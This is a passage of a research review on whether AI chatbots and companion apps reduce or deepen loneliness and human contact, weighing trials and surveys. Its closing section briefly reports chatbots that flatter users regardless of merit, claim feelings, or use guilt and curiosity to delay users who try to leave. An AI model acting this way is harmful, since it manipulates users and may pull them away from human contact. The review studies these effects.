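The average difference in time spent socialising could be due to chance, but the gap between the groups widened over the fortnight, as did the gap in the number of interactions. This would be expected if people needed some days to change their habits. Participants also did not work longer hours without AI. If AI had freed up time that its users spent with friends, those without it should have socialised less.

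The results also bear on whether lost hours or lost occasions matter more. Participants who used AI for longer each day got more time back by giving it up but did not benefit more, whereas those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become part of these participants' routines. This fits the idea of lost occasions, since a person who has used ChatGPT for three years may have got out of the habit of asking anyone else. It is only weak evidence, because people who signed up early may differ from later users in many other ways.

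### How much weight the ChatGPT trial can bear

Unequal dropout is the most serious weakness. Of those assigned to two weeks without AI, 85.9% finished the last survey of the main study, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The bonuses probably explain the difference, since the first group could earn $80 and the second $5.71. Random assignment can't keep two groups alike if different people leave. If the one-day participants with the busiest social lives were the most likely to stop answering surveys, those who remained would be lonelier than the group originally assigned, and two weeks without AI would look better than it was. The bias could just as easily run the other way. The researchers reweighted the data so that people who resembled the dropouts counted for more, and got effects similar in size and direction, but reweighting can correct only for recorded characteristics.

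The team also departed from the analysis it had registered before the trial, which would have compared the groups at the end, adjusting for their scores at the start. The published result comes from a model that uses every survey along the way. This is a sensible use of the data, and the original kind of model gave similar estimates. But the main finding on loneliness was not far from the usual significance threshold (p = 0.028), so the choice of model can matter. The team had also chosen a sample size to detect an effect three times as large.

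The trial also relies on what participants said about themselves. Nobody counted their meetings, and they all knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight. One comparison suggests that this affected the results. Two weeks after the trial, the fourteen-day group reported much less AI use than the one-day group, by 0.43 SD. Usage records, which about half of the original participants shared, showed no reliable difference between the groups in messages or time spent. The records vary widely from person to person, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. But participants may also have overstated, to the researchers or to themselves, how much the fortnight had changed them. If so, their answers about loneliness could have the same bias, and the larger drop in loneliness at follow-up would be less impressive than it looks. That result also comes from only 442 of the 625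 participants.

To find out why loneliness fell, Zhao and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. People who socialised more after one week, or enjoyed it more, tended to be less lonely at the end. The estimated effect through time spent socialising was 0.025 standard deviations, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.057. The analysis was exploratory, and the order of events is uncertain because someone who already feels less lonely may go out more.

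Participants' own explanations give only a little support to the idea that using AI removes occasions for contact with people. When asked how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the fourteen-day group described an improvement and 42.3% little or no change. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, while 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Participants were not asked whom they had gone to for help, so the true share is probably higher than 7.7%. The one-day group's answers would have been a useful comparison, since some people will report a better fortnight whatever they were asked to do.

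Other weaknesses may make the effect look smaller than it is. Nearly a fifth of those who finished the fourteen days had used AI during that time, but the analysis still counted them as abstainers. Participants' friends and colleagues could also still use AI. The trial included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, so the most dependent users may never have entered it. OpenAI helped pay participants through a research grant but had no role in the design or the decision to publish.

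The trial is good evidence that a general assistant can reduce contact between people even when they use it only for tasks. It is less certain whether the reduced contact makes them lonelier. Answering that requires a second trial that measures contact from phone or calendar records and pays both groups enough to stay in the study.

### Asking a chatbot instead of a colleague

A worker who asks a colleague for help admits that she doesn't know something, takes up his time and may owe him a favour. Such concerns can stop people from asking, which management researchers call the help-seeker's dilemma. Asking a chatbot avoids most of these drawbacks, which makes it attractive for questions that used to lead people to talk to each other.

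Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, tested whether doing a task with AI makes workers less inclined to turn to a colleague afterwards. Each of 248 American office workers read ten short imaginary scenarios in which they had a presentation due that day and had worked on part of it, either alone or with an AI assistant. They then rated how much they would value, seek and use a named colleague's feedback, on a scale from 1 to 5.

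With AI, the average rating fell by 0.24 points, and the fall depended on the task:

| Task | Fall in willingness to seek help | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming ideas | 0.41 | yes |
| Checking the work | 0.26 | yes |
| Reassurance about one's own view | 0.17 | no |
| Looking up facts | 0.12 | no |

AI is good at looking up facts, but using it for this displaced little contact between colleagues because participants were already reluctant to bother each other with such questions. Brainstorming is a greater loss, because people who think aloud together learn how the other thinks. Some participants turned to AI for this because they expected better ideas from it.

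Willingness to seek help was 0.31 points lower when people used AI privately than when they used it in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see the exchange. Combining the two results puts private use roughly 0.4 points below working without AI, and shared use about 0.1 points below. Participants explained that in a shared workspace they would not have to describe the problem from scratch, and that colleagues could see they had already tried. It made no difference whether the AI did the whole task or only assisted, or whether it had access to the company's documents.

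Participants reported what they would do in invented situations, which may not match what they do at work. Because they read about working alone and then about working with AI, they could have guessed what the researchers were comparing. Chow and colleagues also recruited only people who used AI several times a week and did not distrust it, so others may react less strongly. The study credibly explains why workers might stop asking, but it doesn't measure how many fewer conversations take place in an office as a result.

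Field studies are few, and their results are mixed. Chow and colleagues cite a survey of service employees in China in which those who worked more closely with AI sought less help from others. They also cite research linking frequent use of AI at work to loneliness, poor sleep and heavier drinking. In the same research, AI use also made employees want more company, and they responded by helping their colleagues more. A worker may therefore ask for less help while offering more. Some of the drop in requests does no harm, since an expert who is often interrupted may welcome fewer of them.

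Students face similar choices. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) describes computing students who fear burdening classmates, looking incompetent or being turned away when they ask for help. AI is available at any hour and carries none of these risks. A chatbot helps students who would have been too embarrassed to ask anyone, but it may also take away the reason for others to join a study group.

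In *To Police or to Guide* (2026), computer science instructors report that fewer students come to them for help and that students interact less with each other. This is difficult to attribute to AI because universities have changed in other ways since the pandemic. But the instructors' accounts point to shame, rather than convenience, as one cause. Some students are ashamed of having used AI and avoid asking a person for help in case the conversation gives them away. Similarly, one of the office workers in the study by Chow and colleagues found it easier to ask for help in the shared workspace because coworkers "already know that I'm using AI".

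## Substitution: can a chatbot do the work of a friend?

The office workers and students who took their questions to a chatbot were not looking for company. Other people are, and someone who would once have rung a friend after a bad day may now tell a chatbot about it. How much that person loses depends on how much of the friend's work the chatbot can do. A full substitute would have to supply:

- relief in the moment, so that people feel less lonely after a conversation than before it;
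- relief that lasts, including on days when they don't talk to it;
- being known by someone who remembers their life and cares how it goes;
- mutual obligation, since friends also ask for help and expect to give it;
- access to further people, as when a friend brings a cousin to dinner.

Few friends provide all of this, and a chatbot that provides only some of it can still help a person who has nobody. People lose out when they give up time with a friend who provided what the chatbot does not.

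### Relief in the moment

The best evidence for chatbots concerns how people feel right after using one. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, two of which suggest that lonely people seek out these products. About 5% of conversations on Cleverbot, one of the oldest chatbot apps, contained an explicit expression of loneliness, and those conversations typically lasted 23 minutes, compared with 10 for the others. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of App Store reviews of Replika, usually in praise of the app, compared with 0.4% of reviews of ChatGPT. Reviews can't show whether an app works, because people it disappointed may have deleted it without reviewing it.

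To test that, the researchers recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had them spend fifteen minutes on one of five activities. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.7 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with a chatbot they took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
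| Chatting with a stranger | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (could be chance) |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot and the stranger brought almost the same relief. But the main analysis included only 54 people who talked to the chatbot and 46 who talked to a stranger, because about half of all recruits failed a check question. The results held when the researchers included those people. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of nearly seven points on the difference between the two groups, which is as large as the relief itself. A stranger could therefore bring twice as much relief as a chatbot, or hardly any. Assignment also wasn't fully random, since anyone who waited more than a minute for a human partner got a chatbot posing as one. The study also compared the chatbot with only fifteen minutes of typing with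 a stranger, which is much less than a friend offers.

To find out why a chatbot comforts people, the researchers had another 1,381 people each spend fifteen minutes with one of three versions, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion called Jessie and by 2.1 with a businesslike assistant. It did not fall with a version that could only convert units, do arithmetic and help with grammar. Participants also rated how heard they felt, for instance whether the chatbot had put itself in their shoes. Jessie averaged 71 out of 100 and the assistant 25. In a mediation analysis, feeling heard accounted for about 6 points of the 6.6-point difference in loneliness reduction between Jessie and the assistant.

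Random assignment supports the claim that Jessie brought more relief than the other versions. The evidence that feeling heard explains this relief is weaker, because people rated both how heard they felt and how lonely they were after the chat. Those whose mood had already lifted may have rated Jessie more kindly.

The basic result held up in a further experiment with 713 people, in which the researchers asked about loneliness only after the chat, in case asking beforehand had influenced the answers. Jessie's users scored 11 points lower on loneliness than people who used the limited version, a difference of 0.40 SD. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds that distraction and talking about oneself are not enough to explain the relief.

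### Relief that lasts

De Freitas and colleagues also followed people for a week. One group talked to the chatbot Jessie for fifteen minutes a day, and the software kept notes on each user between days. The other group only answered the loneliness questions. On average, a session with Jessie lowered loneliness scores from 36.6 to 30.7. But the comparison group scored roughly 36 by the paper's estimates, so Jessie's users began each session about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. Scores fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster in the Jessie group. The researchers suggest that the daily questions may themselves have made people feel cared for.

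The journal version describes the benefit as "momentary reductions". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) calls it "acute rather than durable relief".

In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) compared a chatbot with a human texting partner over two weeks. Dunn had earlier run the coffee-shop experiment with Gillian Sandstrom. The team recruited 296 first-semester students, who may be far from old friends and still making new ones. They randomly assigned each student to text an unfamiliar first-year student every day, text a chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. They instructed Sam to act like a caring friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in.

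UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the fall at around 9%, compared with around 2% for both Sam and the journal. For someone who started at 40 on the UCLA scale, that would be a fall of three to four points after texting a person and less than one after chatting with Sam. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, which fits the results from single sessions, but they did not become less lonely over the two weeks.

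De Freitas points to two weaknesses in this trial. The students had met their partners briefly in person before they began texting, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

The meeting is a serious problem for judging whether typed words do more good when a person writes them, because these students knew the face of the person they were texting and might sit in front of them in a lecture. It is a smaller problem for a student deciding whether to spend the evening with a chatbot or a classmate, because meeting in person is part of what a classmate offers. A poor memory would have made Sam a worse friend. However, Jessie's software remembered its users, and their relief did not last either, so memory alone is unlikely to explain why Sam failed.

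In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups did not reliably differ in loneliness or in social health, a broad measure that includes satisfaction with friends and a sense of belonging. Only 155 people finished, and a trial of that size would probably miss any effect smaller than about 0.45 SD. A large effect in either direction is therefore unlikely, but Replika could easily have had an effect as small as the 0.10 SD that Zhao and colleagues found when they took ChatGPT away.

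The most favourable result from a study longer than a week comes from a trial of an app designed to improve well-being. De Freitas, who worked on the trial, reports that college students who used the app for six weeks became less lonely than students who got nothing, and felt more connected to their university. The app may have worked more like a therapeutic chatbot than a friend. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the conversations and how much from having a daily routine, because the other students weren't given an alternative activity.

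### Being known and being needed

People can feel close to a chatbot. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to the assistant than they did in any human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn losing their chatbot more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

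Feeling close to a chatbot is different from being known by a person. In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley argues that a chatbot gives no sense of "being known by another person", and that no meaningful connection forms because nobody is there. In the studies of Jessie, however, users did feel heard. Sam's results suggest that people need more than that. By the researchers' analysis of the texts, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but it still left students as lonely as the journal did.

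One possible reason is that Sam's users had nobody to support. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a human partner. Li told UBC that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back", and that giving as well as receiving support makes people feel that they matter. This explanation is plausible but untested. The team did not randomly assign students to give support or only receive it, and the human partners differed from Sam in many other ways.

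Companion apps can also imitate a friend's need for care. De Freitas argues that an app that appears needy or distressed engages the user's urge to care for others. A user may then feel obliged to keep it company, although nobody is being helped. He suggests that people could replace human contact this way, giving an app the care that a lonely parent or a friend in trouble would have received. If he is right, users who feel responsible for a chatbot should withdraw from people more than users who merely find it comforting, but researchers have not yet tested this.

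### Access to other people

A classmate can invite someone to a study group, and the people there can invite them somewhere else. A third of the students with human partners swapped contact details at the end of the trial, so two weeks of texting may have led to friendships that the loneliness scores could not yet reflect. A chatbot has no friends to introduce its users to, but it could either encourage them to go out or keep them at home.

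Guingrich and Graziano found that after one week and again after two, people assigned to Replika reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to than people assigned to word games (1.9 against 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5). The difference was gone by the end of the third week. The early result is encouraging because Zohar and colleagues had worried that a companion would dull this wish, but wanting company "right now" could also mean that the chatbot had left people unsatisfied.

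Much of the paper is about participants who saw Replika as humanlike. They were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day. Nobody assigned participants to see it that way, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison with word games. People who readily credit Replika with feelings may also readily credit it with good effects, and these participants scored no better on the separate measure of social health.

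*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that also mixes the two kinds of evidence. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so the season or a holiday could account for either change.

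Random assignment in this trial supports only comparisons between ways of using ChatGPT. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used voice mode ended less lonely than people who typed, and people assigned personal topics ended lonelier than people who chose their own, but both differences were tiny. The researchers also adjusted for time spent chatting, which depended on the assignment. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Someone who types for six minutes may be a keener user than someone who talks for six minutes, so the adjustment can bring back differences between the groups that random assignment had removed.

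The trial also found that people who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. Chat length was not randomly assigned, because participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for events during the month, such as a break-up that left someone both lonelier and keener to chat.

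In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) included the comparison that Fang and colleagues lacked. They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that they found the conversations pleasant. Yet those assigned to talk to AI ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

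This is the strongest evidence so far that using a chatbot for company can reduce contact with people, because participants were randomly assigned and some of the measures were things they could count. Before the trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) wrote in *Pre-Analysis Plan* that AI might either help people cope and so strengthen their relationships, or become a convenient alternative to those relationships. They added that a chatbot might take the user's side in a quarrel and make it harder to resolve. Fréget later told Osmonbekov that such a conversation might leave someone a little less inclined to go out or call somebody.

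The effects could still be small, because the team planned for 8,000 people to complete the trial, enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 SD. It is also hard to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of being told to talk about personal matters every day. People who spend four weeks dwelling on their worries might feel worse even if they only wrote in a diary, and the comparison group had no such task. The team never saw the conversations, and relied on participants to report how often they had talked to AI and how many dinners they had eaten alone.

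### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Duration | Comparison | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, five activities | 15 minutes | Stranger, YouTube or nothing | Less lonely afterwards, about as much as with a stranger |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 7 days | Loneliness questions only | Less lonely after each session, with no build-up |
| Student trial with Sam | 14 days | Human peer or journal | No better than a journal, worse than a peer |
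| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Word games | No reliable difference in loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Cannot show the effect of having a chatbot |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Life as usual | Lonelier, and more dinners alone |

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers asked about loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked minutes after a conversation, while the student trial compared general loneliness before the two weeks with loneliness on day 15. A chatbot that cheers people up for only an hour would reduce loneliness on the first measure but not on the second. Length of use may also matter, but none of these trials can show that a benefit turns into harm over time, because the longer ones also differed in their participants, comparison groups and instructions.

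The comparison group matters just as much. Sitting alone for fifteen minutes with nothing to do made people lonelier, so almost any pleasant activity would seem to help by comparison. De Freitas and colleagues also told participants to avoid other social activity during those fifteen minutes, so using the chatbot could not take time away from friends. The French participants had whole evenings free, and some of those evenings would otherwise have included dinner with somebody. Even if a short experiment shows that a chatbot comforts people, it can't measure what they give up by using one every day.

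Most participants also had little attachment to chatbots. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 71.5% had never used a companion app. Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, 22% of those assigned to the app said they had kept using it, while 62% of those assigned to word games said they had kept playing. People who install Replika by choice may get more from it, or come to depend on it more, than people paid to try it. Surveys have followed such users for up to a year, but without random assignment.

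Very isolated people might benefit more than any of these groups. The students in Li and Dunn's trial were not very lonely at the start and had plenty of classmates to meet, and Dunn suggests that a companion could be more valuable to isolated older people. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness declined. This is encouraging, but she describes no comparison group, and in the one-week study people became less lonely even when they only answered daily questions about loneliness.

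## Do companion apps make people lonely, or do lonely people choose them?

Evidence on people who choose companion apps for themselves comes mostly from surveys, which often find that heavier users are lonelier. In *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, Xiao (2026) surveyed 843 companion-app users aged 18 to 29. Those who used AI more for company tended to feel lonelier (r = 0.35).

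The apps may have made these people lonelier, or they may have turned to the apps because they were already lonely, which researchers call reverse causation. Asking users which explanation is right does not help much. Xiao also asked whether chatting with AI had replaced time with friends and family. Heavier users were more likely to agree (a correlation of 0.44), but they reported meeting friends and family only slightly less often (a correlation of −0.11).

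### How repeated surveys separate the two directions

If researchers survey the same people more than once, they can check which change comes first. The usual method is a cross-lagged comparison. Suppose a thousand people report their loneliness and their chatbot use in January and again in May. Researchers then make two comparisons, with invented results here:

| The same in January | Different in January | Result in May |
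|---|---|---|
| All scored 45 for loneliness | Some used a chatbot daily, others never | Daily users score 47, the others 45 |
| All used a chatbot for 2 hours a week | Some were lonely, others were not | Lonely people use it for 4 hours, the others for 2 |

The first row suggests that use leads to loneliness, and the second that loneliness leads to use. Both can be true at once, in which case users are caught in a vicious circle. In practice researchers fit two equations to everybody's answers:

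loneliness in May = a × loneliness in January + b × use in January

use in May = c × use in January + d × loneliness in January

If d is above zero and b is not, lonely people are choosing the apps and the apps are not making them lonelier.

Tracking chatbot use and loneliness over time is better than a single survey, but it can still mislead. A woman whose partner leaves in January may start talking to a chatbot at once and feel the full loneliness only in May. Her chatbot use would come before the rise in loneliness, but the breakup would have caused both.

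Imprecise questionnaires can also make an app appear to increase loneliness when it has no effect. Suppose that users of such an app really average 50 for loneliness and non-users 40. A user who scored 45 in January was probably less lonely than usual that week, and a non-user who scored 45 was probably lonelier than usual. If half of each person's difference from their group's average is temporary, these users will average 47.5 in May and these non-users 42.5. The app would then appear to raise loneliness by five points. With a more precise questionnaire, where only a fifth of the difference is temporary, the false effect would shrink to two points.

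Random assignment avoids both problems, but the ChatGPT users in the trial by Zhao and colleagues wanted it mainly for tasks.

### A year of surveys in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested both directions by surveying more than 2,000 adults four times in a year. Hedrih (2026) describes the survey in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Half of the participants lived in Britain and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia, and their average age was 40. At each survey they reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so at all.

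Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, and the results differed:

| Measure | Did more use predict more loneliness later? | Did loneliness predict more use later? |
|---|---|---|
| A single question about feeling emotionally isolated | yes | yes |
| A broader scale of social connection | no reliable effect | yes |

Dunn explains the difference in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. How isolated people feel can change within months, whereas their sense of connection to others is more like a stable self-image, which a little chatting would hardly alter. That is plausible, but scores on the broader scale did change for people who went through a breakup, who felt less connected four months later. If chatbots lower people's sense of connection, they probably do so by less than a breakup does, which would not be surprising.

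The result may come from imprecise measurement, which would be less worrying. One question usually gives a noisier result than a longer scale, so it is more likely to show a false effect like the one in the example above. But the single question could also detect a real change that the scale misses. Four months later, a user may feel cut off from others even though he still has friends and knows it. Folk and Dunn's results do not show which explanation is right.

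The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is the better supported of the two, since it appeared on both measures. Error could still have inflated it, because people may not accurately remember how often they used a chatbot over four months. Breakups and other major life events are unlikely to explain the results, since people did not use chatbots more after them, but slowly worsening depression could. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

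### Two studies of Character.AI users

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented personalities, from fictional heroes to romantic partners. *The Rise of AI Companions* is an earlier version of the same paper, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

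Only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, although 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other equally active users. The gap was about as large as the one between single people and people with a partner. Users with fewer friends and relatives were more likely to come for companionship, as one would expect if loneliness leads people to these products. But this link was weak, and network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who came for companionship.

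Among people who used chatbots for companionship, those who told them more about themselves had lower well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) points out that the reverse usually happens between friends. But chat histories donated by 237 users suggest that distress came first. Of the conversations in which people revealed most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was almost certainly unhappy before the conversation began. Zhang and colleagues accept that low well-being may lead people to seek companionship and to confide more. The link between confiding and lower well-being was also not reliable when they grouped users by how they described their chatbot rather than by why they said they used it.

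The same team then followed Character.AI users over time in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). 1,182 people completed the first survey, and 439 of them completed a second about twelve months later. Users who were more engaged at the start tended to remain so. Those who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

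The estimated effect through lost contact is tiny. Each standard deviation of more intensive use went with 0.17 SD less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 SD higher well-being:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 SD

A change of that size would move the average user from the 50th percentile of well-being to the 49th.

The order of events is also unclear, because the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, when they also measured current use and well-being. A man who took up Character.AI because he had had nobody to see for years would contribute to the same result. The researchers adjusted for earlier well-being but not for earlier contact, and they did not test for reverse causation, in which unhappy people go on to use chatbots more. After they accounted for later use, use at the start had no reliable link with well-being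 a year later.

Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Nearly 63% of participants (743 people) did not return, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Heavy users and happy users were less likely to return, and losing happy heavy users could make heavy use look more harmful than it is. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully recover the missing answers.

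Of the 331 people still using chatbots at the follow-up, 173 had described them in terms of companionship at the start, and 217 did so a year later. The more heavily people had used chatbots at first, the more they used them for companionship at the end. People who use a chatbot for companionship therefore did not necessarily start because they were lonely. Some may come for entertainment and become attached through habit, which is a reason to study how a product affects its users as well as who chooses it.

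### Replika users before and after

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what Replika users wrote on Reddit. They identified users by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The analysis covered nearly 2,000 users, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

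The team compared them with three other groups of Reddit users, who had posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither. They matched people on posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress. They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change among Replika users − change among matched users

In an invented example, if the share of posts that sound lonely rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in the matched group, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. Subtracting the matched group's change removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a pandemic or a shift in how people write online.

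After users began posting about Replika, their posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. The users also wrote more about relationships with other people and expressed more grief.

The method assumes that, without Replika, both groups would have changed in the same way. The team's interviews with 18 users of companion apps make this doubtful, because many had turned to an app during a bereavement, a breakup or a lonely period. If a man's wife leaves him in March and he installs Replika in April, his posts will probably become sadder whatever the app does. Matching him with someone whose posts were similar up to February would not account for the separation. Comparing Replika users with ChatGPT users doesn't solve this either, since people don't usually turn to ChatGPT because of a breakup.

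The study also measured language rather than feelings. Software trained on posts from forums about loneliness and mental illness flagged posts that showed signs of either. People who join a Replika forum have a new place to talk about being lonely, so they may write about it more without feeling lonelier.

Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "over time, people stop reaching out". Some of the people interviewed described withdrawing from others, and some had used the app to practise difficult conversations, such as one with a supervisor at work. But the Reddit data don't record whom anyone met, so they can't be used to estimate how common either outcome is. Aledavood's other statement, that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us", is closer to what the evidence supports.

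### Do people with friends gain while isolated people lose?

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, researchers in Singapore, argue in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (2026) that the effects of AI companions follow a "rich-get-richer" pattern. As SmarterArticles summarises it in *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), people with strong relationships use a companion as a supplement, perhaps to rehearse an awkward conversation, while isolated people use it as a substitute and gradually lose the social skills they no longer practise. The researchers built their framework on earlier studies and do not claim to settle cause and effect. Kraut's team had found a similar split between extraverts and introverts among early internet users.

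Some evidence suggests that companion apps help people who already have support. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, but only if they had reported strong support from family and friends at the start. Students with little support showed no reliable benefit.

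Hu also found that students who felt more supported by chatbots were more anxious about dealing with people at the next survey, and that the more anxious students later became lonelier. Feeling supported by AI could therefore reduce loneliness directly while increasing it through anxiety. Hu did not measure how often students met anyone, so the anxiety may have had nothing to do with losing practice with people. Feeling supported is also different from using a chatbot a lot, and a student with good friends may be quicker to see any response as supportive.

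Maheshka, Folk and Dunn asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them prepared for it with AI, while the others talked to AI about something unrelated. According to the Association for Psychological Science, those who had practised were more likely to go on and have the real conversation. This suggests that rehearsing with a chatbot can lead to human contact, but it doesn't show that this happens only for people with plenty of friends.

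The evidence that isolated people lose more well-being is much weaker. In the first Character.AI study, using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree among users with few friends and users with many. Zhang and colleagues tested for a difference between these groups and could rule out all but a very small one.

People who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being on the whole, and the link was strongest among those with small networks, which is the opposite of what the inequality argument predicts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each standard deviation of heavier use went with well-being 0.36 points higher among users whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 points higher among those whose networks were one standard deviation larger. They interpret this to mean that friends do less good to people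 who use chatbots heavily, but it could equally mean that heavy use does more good to people without friends.

People with small networks had lower well-being, but among them, the more intensive users had higher well-being. Stanford HAI nevertheless writes that intense use by people with small networks was associated with poor well-being. The data do not show that heavy use helps, since they come from a single survey and the measure of intensity partly reflects how proud people are of using chatbots. But they also do not support the claim that isolated users suffer more from heavy use.

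Some isolated people may benefit greatly from these products. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, of whom 90% were lonely. Thirty of them said, without being asked, that the app had stopped them thinking about suicide. No one can check what would have happened to them without it, but a theory that these apps only harm isolated users has to explain such reports. *The AI Amplifier Effect*, an interview study of 30 people in romantic relationships with AI (2026), proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in. If so, isolated people could have either good or bad outcomes, although interviews can't show how often each occurs.

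Companions could also widen the gap in well-being without harming isolated users more than others. Suppose that using one for company lowers anyone's well-being by 0.2 SD, and that 30% of isolated people do so but only 10% of people with friends. The average loss would then be 0.06 SD among isolated people and 0.02 SD among people with friends. This argument requires only that isolated people are more likely to use companions and that companions do harm. The surveys support the first premise, though they suggest a smaller difference than in this example. The second remains uncertain, and if companions turn out to help their users, higher use among isolated people would narrow the gap.

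## Design features that change what users want from people

Trials can randomly assign people to versions of the same chatbot that differ in one feature. This separates the product's effect from the effect of who chooses to use it, which surveys of companion-app users could not fully do.

Researchers have tested three features in trials. A relationship-seeking chatbot invites a personal bond, for instance by claiming feelings or showing an investment in the user. A sycophantic chatbot affirms its user's views and choices whatever their merit. Some chatbots also use guilt or curiosity to delay people who are trying to leave. Each feature changed how users felt about the chatbot or how long they stayed with it. Only two of the trials measured anything like how much people saw of each other, and neither found that the feature reduced it.

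### Turning warmth up and down

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces a reply. Kirk and colleagues found the direction in which these numbers shift when a reply is friendly and personal rather than formal. They could then add any amount of that shift while the model was running:

steered activations = normal activations + λ × shift towards warmth

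With steering set to λ = 0, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 behaves as usual. At +1, its replies include jokes, personal confidences, claims to have emotions and experiences, and signs of interest in the user. At −1, they are cold and formal. Written instructions could have produced similar personas, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner, the instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model hardly changed.

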